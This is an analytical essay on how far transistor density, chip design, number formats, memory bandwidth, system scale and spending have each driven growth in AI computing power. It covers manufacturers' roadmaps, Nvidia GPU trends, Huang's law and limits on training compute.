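Energy efficiency will eventually limit computing per dollar as well. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years about $3,000. If chips became ten times cheaper for the same performance but no more efficient, electricity would make up half of the total cost, and further cuts in chip prices would not reduce the electricity cost.

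### What manufacturers plan

Imec's roadmap gives the clearest long-range picture. It tracks the standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble logic. Cell height times gate pitch is a good proxy for logic density. The pitches and heights below come from Shilov. Node names are in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 is "1.4 nm".

| Node | Date | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density gain over previous node |
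|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1.38× |

Even in this plan, from an organisation whose business is to keep shrinking going, these gains multiply to a factor of 3.2 in about twelve years, a doubling about every seven years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 64. The measure misses some of the density that designers gain by filling the space between cells better, but that could not close a gap of this size.

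Nearly all of the gain comes from shorter cells, because the gate pitch hardly changes. One way to shorten cells is to move the power wires out of them. In most chips, power and signals both enter from the front, and power may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before reaching a transistor, losing voltage as it does. Backside power delivery brings power in from underneath. TSMC's version comes with its A16 process. 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, reports that A16 is 8–10% denser than N2P, the improved 2 nm process it builds on, and uses 15–20% less power at the same speed.

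TSMC presented its latest roadmap in Munich in November 2026. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), A16 will enter volume production around the end of the year, with the first chips about a year later and Nvidia reportedly the first customer. A14, due in 2028, will run up to 14% faster than N2P or use up to 23% less power, and its SRAM will hold 48 megabits per square millimetre. That is up from 38.1 megabits in 2025, so SRAM density would double about every nine years, somewhat faster than the recent rate of every twelve years. TSMC plans A13 and A12 for 2029, and claims that A12 will be up to 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, a 3 nm process from 2025. At that rate, manufacturing improvements alone would double efficiency about every 3.3 years.

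Companies do not always keep to such schedules. Intel cancelled its 20A process, which it had planned for 2024. The IEEE's roadmap, the IRDS, has slipped too. An earlier version projected that the tightest wires would reach a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2028, but the date is now 2033, with 7 nm a year later. In 2020, the IRDS already did not count the wires for 2028 among those with a known manufacturing solution. The roadmap attributes the delay partly to better layouts and to advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. Both reduce the need for finer wires.

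### Stacked transistors in the laboratory

After gate-all-around, the industry's main idea is to stack transistors. Every CMOS logic gate contains two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which currently sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other. Intel's experiments suggest that this shrinks logic circuits by 30–50%.

Intel (2023) showed stacked transistors with backside power. TSMC made a stacked inverter, a circuit that turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and it worked at the 48 nm gate pitch of current products. *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes a device imec made in 2024 whose lower transistor had a direct contact from the back. An inverter needs only two transistors, while a processor needs tens of billions that all work and cost little.

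LaPedus (2024), in *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, expected commercial CFET chips in 2031 at the earliest and warned that they may never appear if the industry cannot solve the cost and technical problems. Imec's current plan lists CFETs as a candidate for the A7 node in 2033, and Wccftech reports a version of the roadmap with 2034. The expected date has slipped by about a year each year.

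IBM's "nanostack" attracted more attention than any of these. In June, IBM (2026) announced it as "the world's first sub-1 nanometer chip technology", with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. The design stacks transistors, offsets the upper layer from the lower one, and lets engineers choose different materials for each layer. IBM tested the bonding of the layers, showed a working inverter, and reported a 40% improvement in SRAM scaling. The headline gains are projections of up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than IBM's 2 nm chip.

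The nanostack is nearly twice as dense as the 2 nm chip IBM presented in 2021, so this gain took five years even in the laboratory. IBM sees a path to production in "as early as the next 5 years", which is plausible but optimistic. TSMC began making its own 2 nm chips about four years after IBM's demonstration, and the change to gate-all-around was a smaller step than stacking. IBM (2026) acknowledged in October, when it announced joint research with the software supplier Siemens, that manufacturing at scale still needed "additional advances".

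### Whether stacking can replace shrinking

Stacking transistors raises density per area. If transistors stopped shrinking, a manufacturer could in principle keep to Moore's law by doubling the number of layers every two years, reaching 32 layers after ten years. A CFET has only two layers, so it provides at most one doubling, and in practice less because the wires above the transistors still take up room. Imec expects density to rise by a factor of only 1.23 at the node where it would introduce CFETs.

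Stacking transistors can concentrate their heat in a smaller area. If stacking cuts a circuit's area by 40% and its power by 12%, in line with engineers' projections for one CFET design, heat per unit area rises by 47% (0.88 / 0.60 ≈ 1.47). The lower transistors are also farther from the cooler. Shilov reports imec's warning that stacking will raise thermal resistance and make hot spots worse.

Cost is a deeper problem. Shrinking made transistors cheaper because the same sequence of manufacturing steps produced more of them. If every added layer needs its own sequence, two layers cost about twice as much as one and the cost per transistor stays the same. Defects can raise that cost. If 90% of layers work and the manufacturer cannot test them before joining them, 81% of two-layer chips will work, and only 35% of ten-layer chips. Mustafa Badaroglu, who chairs the IRDS group on further shrinking,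 has told New Electronics that such losses are already reducing cost gains as processes become more complex and chips larger.

Manufacturers sell flash memory chips with well over a hundred layers, and they keep the cost down by etching through many layers in one step. Flash suits this approach because its cells are simple and repetitive, and they produce little heat because only a few are active at any moment. Logic lacks both advantages, so main memory is a better candidate, and manufacturers are working on DRAM with cells in several layers.

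To save money, imec proposes to divide a processor into layers and use the newest process only for the dense logic, much as Intel already does with the dies in its server processors. But imec's *The downside of a general-purpose technology platform* predicts that the dense logic layer will account for most of the cost, so the price of computing would still depend heavily on how cheaply manufacturers can shrink logic.

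Forecasts of transistor costs have been too optimistic. New Electronics' *A question of scale* reports an estimate by Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, that wafers would cost 13% more at each node while the cost per transistor fell by 32%. That requires density to rise by a factor of 1.13 / 0.68 ≈ 1.66 per node. TSMC gives a density gain of 1.15 times for a mixed chip at 2 nm, so the same increase in wafer cost would make transistors only about 2% cheaper. IT之家 mentions forecasts that wafer prices will rise by as much as 20% in 2027 alone.

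### How much room remains

Veedrac argued in 2021 that people who expected progress to end were underestimating what physics allows. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for fifty years, despite many claims that Moore's Law was dead. The IEEE's roadmap at the time implied a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, about 20 times the density of Nvidia's chips in 2021. Beyond that, Veedrac imagined a chip 30 mm square and 4 mm thick, with 100 layers of logic and about 100 trillion transistors. Even that chip would use about two billion atoms per transistor, while DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. New kinds of memory could also replace DRAM, and buyers could spend more.

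This is a sound argument that physics allows much denser computers, but it is much weaker as a forecast. If each of the 100 layers gave off as much heat per square millimetre as an H100, the three-centimetre-wide chip would produce about 77 kilowatts, as much as thirty electric kettles. Veedrac proposed running coolant through channels inside the chip, which engineers have demonstrated, but not at anything like that power.

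A critic in the discussion of the essay argued that energy already limited AI chips, so extra transistors would mostly sit idle. Veedrac replied that chips run well above their most efficient speed. With more transistors, a designer can lower the voltage and clock speed and still do more total work. Reducing the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts, for example, halves the energy of each switch. The reply is sound, but it works only while designers can still lower the voltage, and the buyer has to pay for more silicon to do the same number of operations per second. If transistors no longer get cheaper, that trade is reasonable for a company limited by electricity rather than money.

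The sceptics' case is therefore mostly about economics and heat, and some of the people trying hardest to extend Moore's law see the same problems. According to imec, Luc Van den hove, who led the organisation until recently, has spoken of a "power wall" and a "cost wall" but insists that new technology can overcome them.

Four years after the original essay, Veedrac reviewed its claims and found "a stark lack of progress" in density. Veedrac regretted not foreseeing how serious the stall in SRAM would be. DRAM had done slightly better than expected. Little had been heard about most of the exotic memory technologies, and Veedrac concluded that having ten candidate solutions helps less than it seems when new nanotechnologies so rarely succeed. Veedrac could not tell whether the delays in the IEEE's roadmap meant that shrinking had plateaued or that engineers kept finding easier gains elsewhere.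 Large stacks of logic remained too speculative to judge. The prediction that came true most clearly was that AI companies would become willing to spend far more on computing.

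## How fast AI chips have improved, and how much of it came from density

The peak speed of AI chips has grown much faster than the density of their transistors. The longest consistent record is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for datacenters between 2007 and 2025. They took each chip's peak speed, memory, power and launch price, where possible from Nvidia's own documents, and fitted an exponential curve to each quantity:

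**value = α × e^(βt)**

Here t is the year, and the quantity grows by a factor of e^β each year. A chip's speed also depends on its number format, which is how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulations traditionally use 64 bits, while AI usually needs only 16 or fewer.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
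| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 5% | about 15 years |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its main memory.

The 16-bit figure includes a large one-time gain. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for the earlier years. Among the fastest chips of each year, adding 16-bit circuits and then special units for multiplying matrices raised peak speed roughly tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that equals about 14% a year. Without that gain, the fastest chips would have improved by roughly 48% a year instead of 69%, doubling in speed every 1.8 years instead of every 1.3.

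Epoch AI's earlier studies tracked ordinary circuits and matrix units separately and estimated that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two compete for space on the chip, so a fair measure has to pool them. Pooling seems right for describing what buyers got, but tracking them separately is safer for forecasting, because a chip designer can switch to matrix units only once.

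### Computing per dollar

Launch prices have risen too, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed itself. In the MIT data, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41% a year and doubled every 2.0 years, which happens to be the pace of Moore's law. 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31% a year and doubled every 2.5 years.

In 2022 Epoch AI found almost the same 32-bit rate in a different set of chips. Its 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 included many made for gaming, and their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this was because laboratories had moved to better chips, and it settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years. So the faster growth in recent estimates seems to come mainly from shorter number formats. The comparison is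 rough because the MIT figures omit about a third of the chips, whose prices large buyers negotiate privately, and are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would add two or three percentage points a year.

A newer series from Epoch AI measures the chips that companies actually bought. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

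**performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)**

The series covers 24 chips, including ones from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The series is weak evidence for a long-run trend because it spans only twelve quarters and includes one big change of generation.

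Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. This correction only partly works for the GB300, the best-selling AI chip by value at the end of 2025. (The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 GPU with a general-purpose processor, and Epoch AI counts only the GPU.) Halving the bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but the B300 is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and Epoch AI's figures match the 4-bit speed. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead would reduce growth between the first and last quarters from about 40% a year to about 30%. Which figure is more relevant depends on how much of a buyer's work can run in 4 bits.

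Sellers' margins distort the series as well. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google designs the TPU for its own use, so its "price" is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. The H100's performance per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025 without any change to the chip, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced its real price further. Stronger competition could therefore raise price-performance for several years without technical progress, and a shortage could hide real progress.

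### Why AI chips outran density

An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, the main work in a neural network. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Ordinary cores would fetch three numbers for each of the 64 steps, or 192 in all, while the Tensor Core fetches only the 48 numbers in the three matrices and reuses most of them. Less fetching saves both time and energy. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit Tensor Cores are about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

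Shorter number formats made a similar difference. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 16-bit numbers, so more multipliers fit on the chip. The model also takes up half the memory, and the chip has half as much data to move. Neural networks can usually tolerate the coarser rounding, although engineers have to choose carefully which parts of a model use the shorter formats. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits to its chips in 2016, and its chips now support formats as short as 4 bits.

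Nvidia achieved some of this by making its chips worse at other work, such as the precise simulations some scientists need. The 64-bit speed those simulations depend on peaked in Nvidia's best chips with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has so few 64-bit circuits that AMD's rival chip is 63 times as fast in that format. Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that Nvidia reused the transistors for AI.

The chips also got bigger. Larger dies have more defects, so Nvidia builds in spare cores. The full H100 design has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, but no version on sale has more than 16,896, which lets Nvidia switch off faulty ones. With Blackwell, Nvidia began joining two large dies in one package. It had sold boards with two dies since the 2012 generation, but slow connections between the dies limited the boards' usefulness. The link inside a Blackwell package is fast enough for the two dies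 to work as a single GPU.

Advanced packaging also made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) practical. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it over thousands of short wires. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the highest memory bandwidth among its datacenter chips rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second in one generation. HBM reduces the time a chip's arithmetic circuits spend waiting for data, but it does not raise the chip's peak speed.

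### From the P100 to the GB300

By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 does about 200 times the work of Nvidia's P100, the leading AI chip of 2016, at 5.5 times the price after adjusting for inflation. Transistor counts and die areas make it possible to estimate how much of this gain came from density.

Nvidia gives 15.3 billion transistors and 610 mm² for the P100, and 208 billion transistors for the two dies of the GB300. The area of those dies is less certain. According to sgopaluni, in *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*, a wafer-sized chip of 46,000 mm² is about 57 times as large as a Blackwell die, which implies roughly 805 mm² per die and 1,610 mm² for the pair. That is plausible, since each die would be just under the 858 mm² printing limit. The 200-fold gain then splits into

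**200 ≈ 5.15 (density) × 2.64 (area) × 14.7 (work per transistor)**

| Source of the gain | P100 | GB300 | Factor | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 25 million per mm² | 129 million per mm² | 5.15 | 31% |
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | about 1,610 mm² | 2.64 | 18% |
| Work per transistor | – | – | 14.7 | 51% |

Density therefore accounts for a little under a third of the improvement. It doubled about every 3.8 years. If it had doubled every two years, it would have risen 23-fold. The error in the die area hardly matters, because density's share would fall by only about one percentage point if both dies were as large as chipmaking machines allow.

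The definition of "work" matters more. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, the B300 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second and the P100 about 19 trillion, a gain of 118 times. Density supplied 34% of that gain. If every operation counts equally, however short the numbers, the gain is about 740 times and density's share is 25%.

These shares probably understate the contribution of better manufacturing. Smaller transistors are also faster and use less energy, and the calculation counts those gains as more work per transistor.

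Extra silicon costs money, so the breakdown is different again for computing per dollar. The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 for 5.5 times the price. A dollar therefore bought about 2.5 times as many transistors in 2025 as in 2016, a doubling roughly every seven years. Epoch AI puts the total gain in performance per dollar at 37 times. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper transistors account for about a quarter of that gain and more work per transistor for the rest. The price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, all of which may have changed, so these figures are a poor guide to what a transistor costs to make.

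The rapid rise in work per transistor during the previous decade stopped in the latest generation, at least in a comparison of the H100 and the B300. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² and does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B300 has 2.6 times as many transistors but does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations, or 4,500 trillion per second, so work per transistor fell slightly at a fixed number format. The B300 uses twice as much silicon, which accounts for about four fifths of the gain in 8-bit speed on the logarithmic measure. The 4-bit format increased speed further.

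### How much is left in the other sources

Shorter number formats are the clearest example of a source of improvement that is running out. Formats have already shrunk from 16 bits to 4, and four bits can represent only 16 values. Even if every model could work with one-bit numbers, which can represent only two values, there would be only two more halvings. Each halving usually doubles performance, so together they would add about a factor of four. Models also become less accurate as their numbers get shorter, and converting the numbers takes extra computation.

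Matrix units can still grow, but only by taking space from other parts of the chip. Nvidia has already removed most of the 64-bit circuits, so little space is left to gain there, and matrix units sit idle if the chip cannot fetch numbers for them fast enough.

Dies cannot get much larger, since those in the GB300 are already near the printing limit. Designers can join more of them, and probably will, but four dies cost at least twice as much as two, so extra silicon improves the speed of a "chip" much more than computing per dollar. Rubin, which Nvidia recently started shipping, again has two large computing dies, plus two smaller ones for input and output. It has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as the GB300. Because the GB300 already had two large dies, Rubin could not get a doubling by adding a second.

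Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that Nvidia's past growth rates will last, because so much of the improvement came from short-term solutions such as shorter number formats and joined dies. Their evidence is historical, and they leave a detailed forecast to a later article, but simple arithmetic supports their doubt about further gains from number formats.

### Huang's law

Nvidia's account is much more optimistic. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, is the claim that GPUs improve far faster than Moore's law would suggest. Epoch AI used an early version, a 25-fold improvement every five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. Nvidia presented a later version at a trade show in 2024, with a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

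The later version compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros. This works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which isn't true of many models.

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the law for relying on only five chips and for mixing number formats. They consider the mixture questionable as history and plainly wrong as a basis for prediction, because formats cannot keep shrinking. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Going from 16 to 4 bits is worth a factor of 4 and sparsity a factor of 2, so

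**1,053 ≈ 4 × 2 × 132**

A 132-fold gain in eight years is a doubling about every 1.1 years, close to the original wording of Huang's law. But starting from the P100 inflates the gain, because it was the last major Nvidia AI chip without matrix units. The MIT study covers a longer period and more chips, and even its most generous 16-bit measure, which includes sparsity, grew by 73% a year, compared with 138% for Huang's law.

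A better argument for Huang's law than the 1,000-fold figure is that an AI system's useful work can grow faster than its peak arithmetic speed if engineers can relieve other limits. Those limits often constrain the system more than peak speed does.

### Memory bandwidth and system design

A chip cannot finish a task before it has done the arithmetic, or before it has moved the data:

**time ≥ the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)**

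A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format, which fits in the memory of one B300. To write the next token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read every parameter once and perform about 140 billion operations. The reading takes 17.5 milliseconds at the B300's bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

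Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 280 simultaneous users. On a P100, it became the limit at about 26. The number has risen because the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips grew 30% a year faster than their memory bandwidth. In the MIT data, bandwidth per dollar improved by only about 8% a year, which means it doubled every nine years. Price-performance for work that depends entirely on bandwidth has improved at a far lower rate than any of the headline figures. A shortage of memory chips is now pushing prices up.

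AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, make the problem worse. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post for Nvidia (Koparkar, 2026), cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. A model keeps intermediate results for all the earlier text in a conversation. These results are different for each user, so serving more users at once does not reduce the amount of data that must be read for each one. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the capacity of high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory or to disks.

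Linking more chips together can greatly increase how much each one produces. The investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis measurement of the same B200 chip running the same model in two systems. In an ordinary server with 8 GPUs, each chip produced 941 tokens per second. In a rack that connects 72 GPUs with fast links, each produced 4,130, or 4.4 times as many, with no change in the chip's peak speed or transistor density. The larger system can spread the model's parameters over the whole rack, so each chip stores and reads fewer parameters and uses each one to serve more users.

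Operators can also use separate sets of GPUs to read a user's prompt and to write the answer, because reading mostly requires arithmetic and writing mostly requires memory bandwidth. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform does this, so that the system uses a larger share of both its arithmetic capacity and its bandwidth. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) predicts more specialisation of this kind, because agents vary widely in how much computing they need per unit of bandwidth.

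The best evidence that system design has a large combined effect comes from Epoch AI. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Both figures include the effect of buying more chips, so dividing the first by the second removes that effect. The result, about 1.8, is how much the world's AI hardware improved at running agents relative to its peak speed. Because the comparison uses 8-bit speed, the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic does not inflate the growth in raw computing.

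A factor of 1.8 in one year is well above the 1.4 that a doubling every two years implies. But it comes from a single year in which large racks like the 72-GPU one were replacing small servers, and that replacement may be another one-off step. The result also depends on the kind of agent work the index assumes.

Nvidia's own figures are far higher. It says that a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Koparkar reports that Rubin racks do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors, so density cannot explain much of that gain. The "up to" figures also come from conditions that Nvidia chose because they favor its new product most, often very fast responses that the older system can barely deliver. In November Nvidia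 (2026) reported that Rubin led the agent tests in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. That result supports the claim that Rubin is the fastest system, but it does not show that a typical customer will see a 30-fold gain.

Software can produce equally large gains. According to Wing, three changes to an open-source program raised the output of AMD's MI355X on one model from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second between February and May 2026. A 19-fold gain on an unchanged chip means the original software was using only a small part of what the hardware could do, and engineers can recover that waste only once. When a system is already close to the limits of its arithmetic and memory, more output requires faster circuits or more bandwidth, and the density of DRAM, which HBM is made from, is rising only slowly.

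## Where the growth in AI computing power comes from, and what limits it

Developers have increased training compute mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer, and partly by using faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each factor has grown since 2018 among the ten largest models at any given time.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
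| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

The shares follow from the method described earlier. For chip speed,

ln 1.41 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 / 1.294 ≈ 27%

The exact shares depend on which models the analysis includes. For the five largest models alone, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth. If the trend starts in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows by 1.6× a year, which would raise its share to about a third.

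Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.65× a year, while fitting a trend directly to training compute gives 4.17×. Developers often publish only some of the figures, so Epoch AI fitted each rate to a different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.27× a year, close to the direct estimate. Developers may also have run their chips closer to peak speed, but only 22 models have data on this. The apparent gain of 1.1× a year would explain about 7% of the growth.

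If chips had stayed as fast as they were in 2018 and nothing else had changed, training compute would have grown about 2.6× a year (1.69 × 1.53), still doubling every nine months. Over eight years, it would have increased about 2,000-fold instead of 31,000-fold. Even that estimate is probably too high, since slower chips would have attracted less investment.

Higher transistor density supplied about 31% of the gain in chip speed from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300. Since faster chips supplied 27% of the growth in training compute, density's share of that growth was about 8%. Using density's own growth rate on those chips, about 1.2× a year, gives about 14% (ln 1.2 / 1.294). The second estimate is higher because speed rose faster between those two chips than in Epoch AI's sample. By either estimate, packing transistors more closely directly supplied only about a tenth of the growth. It also helped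 indirectly, by letting data centres do more computing with the same power.

The growth can also be split into higher spending and more computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown by 5× a year since 2020 and the cost of training by 3.5× a year. Computing per dollar therefore improved by 5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.43× a year, which accounts for 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Higher spending accounts for the other 78%. Longer training runs count as higher spending here, because the developer pays for the chips for more months.

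### The largest supercomputers

Data on the machines themselves show a similar pattern. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The leading system at the start of the period was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research, and at the end it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

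| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.5× |
| AI chips | 28,000 | 200,000 | 1.6× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9× |

Speed per chip also grew by 1.6× a year, so more chips and faster chips contributed about equally. This growth in chip speed is faster than Epoch AI's 1.41×, probably because the leading systems use the newest chips. Performance per dollar improved by 2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3× a year, in line with the other estimates.

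The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates could be off by a factor of three. Some of the growth came from a one-time change, as commercial money entered a field that governments had previously led. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the sample in 2019 and about 80% by 2025. Their systems grew by 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for public ones.

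So far, the largest systems have grown faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a system with the capacity of one million H100 chips in June 2027. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's next site, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates use different number formats, but that should have little effect on the comparison.

### Total supply

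The world's supply of AI computing power has grown more slowly than the computing power used in frontier training runs. Epoch AI reported in October that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The rate was about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. If so, buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet in the sales figures.

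These are estimates, because chip companies rarely disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers the numbers from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and in most of its uncertainty ranges the high end is about twice the low end. It counts chips when they are delivered, but a data centre may take months to install them.

Dividing the growth in supply by the improvement in price-performance gives a rough estimate of how fast spending has grown:

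**growth in spending ≈ 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7× a year**

The price-performance figure covers 2023 to 2025, while the supply figure covers 2024 to 2026. The units also differ. Epoch AI counts supply in 8-bit operations, and price-performance measured that way improved by only about 1.3× a year, which would put spending growth at 1.9× a year. The earlier, lower estimate of spending growth fits better with the accounts of the largest cloud and internet companies, whose capital spending has grown by about 70% a year.

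On these figures, better chips accounted for between 29% and 44% of the growth in new computing capacity, and 22% of the growth in compute used for frontier training runs. Training compute grew faster than supply because leading developers ran their chips for longer and took a larger share of the world's chips.

### Why training cannot keep outgrowing supply

The compute in a training run is a product of four terms:

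**training compute = world capacity × developer's share × part of that share used for the run × running time**

The two shares cannot exceed 100%, and running time has an economic limit, so in the long run training compute cannot grow faster than the world's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves them room to grow by using a larger share. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably a little over one million. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but used much of it for cloud customers and products such as recommendations.

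Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share after n years is

20% × (4/3)ⁿ

Their share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. If the world total grows by only 2.5× a year, the current growth rate of sales, their share reaches 100% after 3.4 years, in the first half of 2029. They would have to slow down before then, because Google, Meta and other buyers would still want chips.

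The assumption that the two companies will quadruple their computing power each year is plausible for now. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that spending on computing was growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this growth comes from renting competitors' computers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic the equivalent of at least 300,000 more H100s but did not add to the world's supply of chips.

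Developers could also devote more of their own computing power to a single training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If training compute grows by 5× a year and supply by 2.5×, the ratio of training compute to supply doubles every year, so a tenfold reserve lasts about 3.3 years. A training run that used an entire supercomputer would leave it no capacity for experiments or for running finished models.

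### The length of a training run

Training runs cannot get much longer because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer who starts a very long run today may finish later than a competitor who waits for better chips and methods.

A simple model gives the best length. Suppose that a developer wants to finish on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, with whatever is available then, so

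**effective compute ∝ L × e^(−rL)**

This is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI uses algorithmic progress of 3× a year and price-performance growth of 1.35× a year, which gives r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is then L = 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Because both rates are uncertain, it could be between 6 and 14 months.

Training time for the largest language models has grown by 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, although the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing else grows faster to make up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6× a year.

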